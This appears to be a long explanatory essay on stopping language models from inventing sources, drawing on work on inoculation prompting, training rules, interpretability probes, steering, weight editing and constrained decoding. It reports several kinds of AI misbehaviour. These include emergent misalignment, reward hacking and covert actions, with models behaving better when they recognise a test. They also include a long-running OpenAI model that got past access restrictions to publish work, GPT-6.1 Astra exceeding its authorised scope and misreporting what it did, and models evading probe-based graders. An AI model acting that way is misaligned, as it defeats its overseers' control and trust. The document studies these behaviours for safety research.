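One simple experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to other requests. When every training prompt also contained the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later requests in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

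Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction to speak Spanish makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Training pushes the model towards each token in the examples in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model would start its answer to an English question with a Spanish word 1% of the time. The push is then 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction does not make the capitals more probable, so the model still has to learn those.

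Tan and colleagues found that the same method reduced emergent misalignment. They used three datasets, one of insecure code, one of cheating on tasks and one of unpopular tastes in art and music, and added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to all the training prompts. The models still learned the behaviour in each dataset, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions once the sentence was removed. A very similar prompt that described a model writing code, without mentioning any flaw in the code, had no such effect. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

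The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method can also work in reinforcement learning, where a model finds the bad behaviour for itself. When they told the model during training that cheating on the coding tasks was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a different result for two small Qwen models on number puzzles, which they could either solve or pass by cheating. Adding a sentence raised cheating during training to nearly 100%, and removing it eliminated cheating almost entirely. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the narrow behaviour persisted without the added sentence, perhaps because that sentence described general malice rather than the insecure code.

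How a model is taught that cheating is acceptable also matters. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that training a model beforehand on documents that present cheating as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to cheat.

If some example answers contain invented references that nobody has caught, a developer could apply the method by adding a training prompt such as "You sometimes invent references", which might stop the model from learning the habit along with the rest of the answer. However, Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, though very rarely, and that a system prompt about the security of code could bring the misalignment back. (The paper gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.)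 If invented references behaved the same way, a deployer's instruction that mentions inventing sources, even to forbid it, might undo some of the benefit.

### Rules against judgment

If narrow training can teach broad lessons, how a developer presents a rule may matter as much as the rule itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken somewhat different positions on this.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate good values and judgment, and to explain the rules they do set. They argue that rules can't anticipate every situation and that a rule without a reason may teach the wrong lesson. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when this does not help the user. The model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user, and carry that attitude into everything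 else.

Judgment handles some citation requests better than a rigid rule does. A novelist might ask for the bibliography of a fictional professor, and a teacher might want a false reference for a class on spotting them. A model that applied "do not invent sources" rigidly would refuse both. A model that took into account the reason for the rule, which is that readers rely on references to find real works, would write the false references and label them as false.

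Askell and colleagues also list the advantages of clear rules. Such rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into bad behaviour. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The constitution therefore keeps some absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. One is a ban on helping anyone with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Honesty is not a hard constraint, though the constitution describes it as close to one.

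By these criteria, references are a fairly good case for a rule. Models only partly know which of their references are real, so their judgment is weakest where the rule applies, and anyone with a catalogue can identify a violation. A rule against presenting an invented source as real would also need no exceptions for the novelist and the teacher.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on stated rules and on its order of authority among the company, developers and users. Some of its rules apply whatever a developer or user asks for, while others are defaults that they can change. A user can look up what a model should do in a given case, and anyone who disagrees with a rule can point to the sentence they object to. Separate clauses are also easier to test than good judgment, because testing judgment needs a grader who has good judgment too. Guo and Wolfe could write a short conversation for each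 clause of the Model Spec.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI also gives reasons for many of its rules and Anthropic also has an order of priorities. With a long list of rules, the model still has to work out what to do in cases the list doesn't mention, and training on the list may not teach it how.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that examples with explanations reduced misbehaviour much more than examples without them. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a specification that explained its values were less likely to reinterpret its rules to justify breaking them than models trained on the bare rules.

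Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b separately on three versions of the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two are useful for testing because the original model had no such preferences. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another gave as the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the one about America. The models learned the preferences and could give the matching reasons for them.

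The researchers then trained the models further with rewards for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of such requests to 82% after 60 rounds of training. Models with a constitution reached 60% at that point, but had caught up by 120 rounds. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65%. Putting the constitution back into the prompt afterwards did not restore the refusals.

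Training with bare rules, assigned rules or explained rules made little difference to any of this. The trained models did not seem to have forgotten the rule against harm. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rule didn't apply, for instance because an object was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. All three versions led to these excuses about equally often.

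This result is limited evidence against explaining rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained one fairly small model once on each version, and they rewarded the opposite of the rules, which a developer would not do deliberately. They also used an odd reason. The model avoided harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and that reason hardly applied to a harmful request that seemed unlikely to affect that trust. An explanation based on the harm itself might have worked better.

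A model with a citation rule could generate similar excuses, such as that a half-remembered reference is not really invented or that the user will check it anyway. A precise rule leaves less room for these excuses, but the experiment suggests that a strong enough reward for breaking it will produce them however the rule is written.

### Training against a named fault

A developer can train a model directly against one specific fault instead of teaching it a general attitude. This often eliminates the fault in tests, but the improvement may not extend much beyond them.

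Kutasov and colleagues report that after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial scenarios similar to a blackmail test, its blackmail rate on that test fell to nearly zero. In situations far from the training scenarios, however, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In their experiments, this kind of training reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. They consider this risky because developers lose a way of detecting the problem while most of it remains.

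The largest published attempt of this kind is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

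Training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, and the reduction held in situations the training had not covered. But if a model acts covertly in 0.4% of relevant situations, independently each time, the chance of at least one covert action in 30 situations is still about 11%. Schoen and colleagues also found rare but more serious misbehaviour when they searched for it. The training mostly, but not entirely, stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them beforehand.

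The models often noted in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that recognising a test reduced covert actions and that not recognising one increased them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests. The models may have learned "do not act covertly", but they may also, to an unknown extent, have learned "do not act covertly when someone is testing you". Distinguishing the two would require evaluations that a model cannot tell from ordinary use.

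Citation tests can underestimate how often a model invents sources in ordinary use. A long series of requests for references in a fixed format looks very different from a student's question about an essay, and a model could be more careful with the test requests than with the student's question.

Later training may also weaken the effect. Khursheed and colleagues note that the effects of anti-scheming training weakened only slightly after further training for general abilities. They suggest this may be because that later training, unlike their own, did not reward the opposite behaviour.

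### When the task wins

In 2026, models broke rules to complete tasks even outside deliberately adversarial experiments. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI staff were using on a limited basis. They told it to post the results of one project only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The project used a public benchmark whose instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions on outside access and submitted its work publicly.

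OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries. After this and similar incidents, the company paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can stop the session if needed. It then restored limited access and reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

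OpenAI also explained that earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met such a restriction. A model that respected limits would do this, but so would one that gave up easily, and the difference became visible only with a more persistent model.

Part of the problem was that models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, as OpenAI found with its own models. Training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. A model given a rule against inventing sources at the start of a long research task could likewise forget it before reaching the bibliography.

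In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking them, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name.

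OpenAI reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so progress on a rule in one version can reverse in the next.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task gets difficult. The same trade-off arises when a user asks for ten references and the model knows only four.

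OpenAI has not established why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its limits. The company plans to investigate the cause and to continue developing the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

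## Changing the computation inside the model

When an ordinary program stops respecting a limit, an engineer can look for the line of code that sets it. OpenAI cannot do this for GPT-6.1 Astra, because no such line exists. The code that runs a language model only does arithmetic, and it does the same arithmetic whether the model is writing a real reference or a false one. The difference comes from the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Goyal trained, has about 8 billion weights, and nearly all of them contribute to every token.

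Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights without anyone having to understand them, which is partly why it can teach something other than the intended rule. Interpretability researchers, who study what models compute internally, try to find the part of the computation that produces an invented reference and change that part directly.

### Features and circuits

Switching off a neuron that is active when a model invents a reference could damage abilities that have nothing to do with references. A neuron is a unit inside the model that combines many activations into one number, and most neurons take part in several unrelated functions. The usual explanation, given in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own.

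Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, consisting of 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A circuit is a group of features that influence one another and together produce some behaviour.

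Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to make "Austin" more likely. To test this, the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The test was necessary because the substitute only approximates Claude's activations, so a circuit found in it is a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model computed.

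### A refusal that familiar names switch off

One of their successes concerns how Claude declines to answer. When they ran it as a base model on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", a guess, since Batkin is not a known sportsman. When they asked for Batkin's sport in the chat format, Claude apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

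Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features they call "can't answer". Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the assistant declines by default. "Unknown name" features, which are also active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the group's activation.

The model answers only when something suppresses this default. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it activates features specific to Jordan. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups of features. A separate path from Jordan and sport to "basketball" then determines the answer.

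The same circuit is involved when Claude gives a false reference. When the researchers asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Claude declined. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Claude's familiarity with his name had weakened the refusal, even though it could not correctly name one of his papers. Once it started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

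Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by switching groups of features on and off:

| Question | Normal answer | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" on | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Known answer" off | Sometimes a word that suggests uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Unknown name" on | Does not decline |
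| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" on | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | "Known answer" strongly off | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the explanation, but the third does not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

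This circuit is a crude internal version of "do not invent sources". It tests whether a name is familiar, which is the wrong test, because Claude can be familiar with an author without having learned the title of any of the author's papers. Claude should therefore be most likely to give a false reference when it recognizes the name but doesn't know the details. The request about tiredness among nurses contains no unfamiliar name to support the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics also suppress the refusal, but their examples all concern people's names.

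The Karpathy answer would also pass a simple catalogue search, because the paper exists. Only a check of the authors would find the error.

### Probes for truth and answerability

Tracing circuits takes hours per prompt. A probe takes less work because it needs only activations and labeled examples. Goldberg cited two probing studies to support his view that telling a model "don't hallucinate" can work.

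For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and ran two open models on them. They trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the activations from five topics, then tested it on the sixth. It was right 71% of the time for one model and 83% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. When one of the models was shown a few labelled examples and asked to judge the statements directly, it was right at most 56% of the time.

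Azaria and Mitchell also explained why a model might write something false even if its activations distinguish true from false. The model can't revise a token after generating it. After "Pluto is the smallest", few endings are correct, and GPT-4 finished the sentence incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

The other study Goldberg cited, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found strong indications that a model's internal states represent a question as unanswerable even while the model makes up an answer to it.

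*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) examines where in an answer the signal is strongest. For one version of Mistral-7B answering trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the answer scored 0.71 on the same scale as Naboulsi's probes, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the tokens that contain the actual answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, scored 0.85. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the score was 0.76. If references behave like trivia, a model's activations would contain a weak warning before it starts to cite and a stronger one only after it has written the title.

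They also found that models leave some of this information unused. They had a model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick one answer. For some groups of questions, this was 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than ordinary methods of choosing. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

However, Orgad and colleagues' probes seldom worked on other kinds of task. They trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scored above chance, but usually no better than a simple measure based on the probabilities of the output tokens. Probes carried over mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

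Tests from 2026 add detail to this picture but don't change it much. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies, which are told to please the user. A probe trained on another kind of lie scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it was wrong more often than right. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, which suggests that variety in the training examples matters.

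The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. When the statements contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled almost every true one false and every false one true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes on medical questions largely still worked when the style of language changed but broke down when the questions came from a different collection, even if both collections were exams. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) detect claims that a supplied document does not support. On a new dataset, they scored between 0.84 and 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, although their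 training data had included summaries. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on 600 pairs of different tasks. They scored above chance on 587 of the pairs, but for tasks that needed different kinds of reasoning they averaged only 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other.

Naboulsi's results fit this pattern, since only the probe trained on citations worked on citations, and even its score of 0.886 is low for enforcing a rule. If the probe's scores for real and invented citations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the invented citations would also reject nearly half of the real ones, and one that catches 99% would reject almost three quarters.

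There is also some doubt about what the probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect "knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". A recall signal would still be useful for references, because a model that recalls a whole reference is usually right. But it would probably miss the Karpathy error, because the model had surely learned the title of that famous paper and only its connection with Karpathy was false.

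### Steering

Unlike a probe, steering changes the activations, usually by adding a fixed direction:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is a list of the same length, and α sets the strength. To find v, researchers typically average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. A negative α steers away from the behaviour. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal once v is no longer added.

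Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the internal states of Llama models differ between genuine and fabricated answers, and they used the difference to guide the models towards fewer fabrications. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents "this passage does not contain the answer". They added each candidate direction to the activations and measured how much more or less often the model declined to answer.

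A direction for abstaining would work like a permanent push towards "I cannot verify a source for this". The trouble is that a fixed push acts on every request. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, a model scores declining 3 points lower than giving a reference when the subject is obscure, and 6 points lower when it is famous. Suppose also that each unit of α adds one point to declining. Converting the scores to probabilities in the usual way gives:

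| Strength α | Chance of declining, obscure subject | Chance of declining, famous subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how steering by a fixed amount changes the threshold at which the model declines without making it better at telling the two subjects apart. A developer could steer only when a probe detects an unfamiliar work, but the result would be limited by the probe's accuracy.

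In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, including a tendency to make up facts. They called these directions persona vectors. To find each one, they had a model answer the same questions under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted the second set's average activations from the first's. Adding the vector for making up facts to the activations of two small open models made them invent more facts. When fine-tuning had made a model more prone to invention, subtracting the vector reversed much of the change.

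Stronger steering also reduced the models' general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. One likely reason is that the direction for one trait overlaps with the directions for others, much as a neuron takes part in several functions. Another is that adding a large steering vector produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards limited the trait and reduced general ability less than steering the finished model did. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the added sentence.

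Steering can also make a model follow written instructions. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations on a prompt with an instruction and on the same prompt without it. The instructions concerned format, length, and which words to include. Adding this difference to the activations made models more likely to comply, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. They could also combine the differences for several instructions. A written instruction gets further back in the text as a conversation grows, but software can add the difference at every token, so steering may be a good way to keep a rule active over a long task.

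But Stolfo and colleagues tested only rules about the text itself, such as keeping answers short, which a model already has the ability to follow. A model steered towards real references still has to produce the right title. Steering can at most make it use what it learned in training, or decline to give a reference.

Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can do it with an open model, but someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude through a website cannot.

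### Using a probe as the grader

Developers can also use the information in a model's activations to train it. Goyal needed a program that looked up every reference, and no such program exists for most other factual claims. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using probes as graders instead.

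Researchers had Gemma answer many factual questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label the claims in the answers as supported or not. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When the estimate is high, Gemma writes a remark that keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. Two more probes grade the remarks, one for retractions and one for corrections, and Gemma is trained on the grades with reinforcement learning.

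In one example, Gemma mentions studies by "Tramontano et al. (2003)" and then interrupts itself to write that there is no established research by these people. This is close to what a rule against inventing sources should produce, though the model cannot look up either statement.

The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so high scores on those two cannot make up for a grade near zero.

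The grading cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

With the probes running and the remarks inserted into its text, the trained Gemma model made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Most of that reduction depended on the probes, since the trained model made only 10% fewer without them. The original model made about 31% fewer with the probes and remarks. Much of the benefit came from the remarks, because the model wrote fewer false claims after them. The trained model alone made as many claims per answer as the original (about 63), so it had not improved just by writing less. Its largest drop on ten standard benchmarks was two points.

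The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model fixed or retracted 58% of those, averaged over test questions in eight areas, including citations. Out of every 100 false claims, the probes therefore missed 44, the model failed to fix or retract about 24 that were flagged, and it fixed or retracted about 32. About 15% of the flagged claims were not false.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, gives three possible reasons why the model did not already use this information. The model may be unsure whether a task calls for facts, because developers also ask models to write fiction. Post-training may have rewarded fluent guesses. Or the model may check a fact in earlier layers than those that write it, without a strong connection between them.

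Using a probe as a grader, rather than only to read activations, creates a risk that the model will raise its score by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects false claims. The claims would still be false, and the developer would have lost a way to find them. Goodfire avoided this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the text written by the model being trained, so that model can affect the score only through its text. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's.

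The model could still learn to write text that fools the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues measured the final results with Gemini instead of the probes, so the improvement is probably real. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so the probes have probably learned to accept any kind of claim that Gemini wrongly accepts.

Other experiments have gone worse. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), penalising a model according to a probe's score made the activations drift at the layer the probe was reading. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

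*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) surveys earlier work on training models against probes and reports mixed results. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that weigh many tokens at once, the kind Goodfire used. Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector could produce either honesty or better evasion, depending on the set-up.

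### Editing the weights

Unlike steering, which has to be applied every time the model runs, an edit to the weights is permanent. The best-known method for changing single facts this way is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. They first traced where GPT-2 retrieves a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by corrupting the model's activations and restoring them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

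ROME treats one weight matrix there, W, as a lookup table. The activations k that represent "Eiffel Tower" go in, and W × k, which carries information about the tower, comes out. To replace that output with a new one, v*, the method changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − W × k) × uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀ × k equals 1 and uᵀ multiplied by the activations for other subjects is close to 0. The new matrix therefore gives v* for the Eiffel Tower and nearly the old output for everything else. After such an edit, the model placed the tower in Rome, including in wordings that the researchers had not used for the edit.

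Hase and colleagues later showed, in 2023, that the tracing step does not predict which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact. In the same year, Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether edits carry over to related facts. If an edit changes who a person's mother is, for example, the model's answer about that person's grandparents should change too. The editing methods mostly failed this test, and writing the new fact in the prompt worked better. Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that many edits in a row make a model forget other things, first gradually and then suddenly. They later traced some of the worst failures to a flaw in how the code for ROME computed the edit, so part of this damage was avoidable.

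A developer could use editing to fix some citation errors, such as a model's habit of crediting one paper to the wrong people. But "do not invent sources" covers every paper that does not exist, so a developer cannot implement it by correcting papers one at a time. The developer would have to change the mechanism that determines whether the model cites a source or declines, such as the "can't answer" circuit, and no published edit has done that reliably.

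### Retargeting the search

The methods described so far change one behaviour or one fact at a time. In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more ambitious strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that good enough interpretability tools would let people align an AI system directly.

It assumes that the model has an internal concept close to what people want, such as "what the user intends". Wentworth thinks this likely because he expects different minds that learn about the same world to arrive at many of the same concepts. It also assumes that training produces a general search process inside the model, which can look for ways to achieve almost any goal. If both assumptions hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then connect them so that the search pursues the concept.

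When a model gives references, the search process might currently look for an answer that a grader would score highly. Researchers would change its target to "a reference to a work that exists and supports this claim". Because they would set the goal directly, they would not have to hope that training had taught the right behaviour out of several that score the same. Choosing the goal would still be hard, as Wentworth accepts.

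The main objection to retargeting a model's search process is that a capable model may not have one, or may use it for only a small part of its work. Suppose a model comes up with ten possible plans and picks the best. Changing the goal only changes which plan it picks, so the result still depends almost entirely on how it came up with the ten. A model that has learned to suggest ten plausible but invented references would still pick an invented one after retargeting.

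Shortcuts learned for one goal may also be useless for another. A chess program learns to judge whether a position is likely to win, but those judgements would be of little help if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answers that a general search would include general ways of finding shortcuts for new goals, as well as knowledge of the world that is useful for almost any goal. Critics doubt this because they expect trained systems to remain closely fitted to the tasks they learned on. They also doubt that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to their brain.

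Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. The model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is some evidence that a model can hold a goal and work towards a different one when someone changes it, which is a small version of what Wentworth has in mind.

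But that goal was a single word in one line of a poem. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model had not planned or their tools missed the plan. In most of the prompts they traced, several mechanisms ran in parallel, some of them shortcuts, and nothing looked like a single process that takes a goal as input. They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The features related to that goal were active in every conversation, because training had tied them to the assistant character. A goal stored this way would be harder to replace than a planned rhyme.

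These findings come from one small model and a method that explains about a quarter of prompts, so they cannot rule out a general search process, especially in newer models that plan over long tasks. For references, Wentworth's other assumption has a more immediate problem. The closest thing to "this source exists" that anyone has traced in a model is "this name is familiar", and a search process aimed at that would repeat the Karpathy error.

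## Enforcing the rule with checks outside the model

A program outside the model can compare the model's references with a catalogue, so it doesn't need an internal concept of a real source. While the model is writing, the program can block every token that would produce a reference not in the catalogue, or it can look up each reference once the text is finished.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

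An instruction in the prompt can only make a token less likely, but constrained decoding can rule it out. Before the software turns the scores into probabilities, a program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which becomes a probability of zero. The remaining tokens then share the full 100%:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

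At every step, the program recalculates which tokens to allow, because this depends on what the model has already written. The pattern of allowed and forbidden tokens is called a mask.

Suppose a deployer has a list of three real papers. Paper 3141 is about sleep in nurses, 3178 is about shift work and diabetes, and 5926 is about zebrafish. The model has to cite by identifier and writes two digits per token. (The numbers are made up.)

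| Step | Token | Model's probability | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31 | 20% | 80% |
| Start | 59 | 5% | 20% |
| Start | anything else | 75% | 0% |
| After 31 | 41 | 3% | 75% |
| After 31 | 78 | 1% | 25% |
| After 59 | 26 | 0.1% | 100% |

Without the mask, the model would write one of the three identifiers in about 0.8% of attempts. With it, the model writes 3141 in 60% of attempts and each of the other two in 20%. As long as the software lets the model finish, the output is always an identifier on the list, whatever the prompt, the temperature or the weights.

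The cited paper may still be irrelevant. With the mask, the model cites the zebrafish paper in 20% of attempts, although without it that paper would make up only about 0.6% of the model's valid answers. The mask checks whether a token can lead to an identifier on the list, but not how likely the model is to produce the rest of that identifier. Once the model has written "59", it can only complete the zebrafish paper's identifier. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that this is a general property of masks. In its toy example, one token starts 40% of the masked outputs but only about 6% of the unmasked model's valid outputs.

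The deployer has to close two other gaps. If the list has no entry for "no suitable source", the model has to cite something even when none of the papers fits. The mask covers only the place where the identifier goes, so the model can still write "as Lindqvist and Osei showed" in the paragraph above it.

Long lists of permitted values used to be a practical obstacle. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service accepts at most 1,000 values and Google's Gemini fails at about 120. The paper's method merges the shared beginnings of the strings into a tree and works out the allowed tokens for each branch in advance. It prepared a list of 100,000 strings in 67 milliseconds. A list that size is still far smaller than a full catalogue, but the method is fast enough for a system to run a search first and then restrict the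 model to the results.

Xu and Bouyarmane tested the method on sorting short texts into fixed categories. When Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, sorted a set of banking questions, only 6.6% of its answers named a real category, and 4.8% of all its answers were right. With the mask, every answer named a real category and 24.8% were right, so most of the invalid answers became valid but wrong ones. On another task, the mask lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B from 72.4% to 63.0%, though accuracy recovered when the model reasoned before answering.

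Identifiers made of arbitrary digits make the choice harder, because a model has little reason to connect the identifier 3141 with nurses unless the prompt lists the papers. *GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used words from the papers instead. A model described the problem, methods, results and contributions of 11,359 papers on language technology in short phrases, and the first 12 tokens of each phrase became an identifier. A second model learned to generate the identifiers of papers related to a given paper, and a mask restricted it to identifiers in the collection.

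Every identifier the model produced belonged to a real paper, but some of the papers were unrelated to the query. A separate program therefore looked up each candidate in a map of related papers and dropped those with no connection. This raised the share of related papers in the top 20 results by about 13% in relative terms, compared with merging the result lists without the map.

### Letting a program copy the record

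A mask can guarantee an identifier, but readers also need the authors, title and year, which models often get wrong. The system Stefan Szeider describes in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* never lets the model write these details. It connects the model to DBLP, a computer science bibliography with over 6 million publications.

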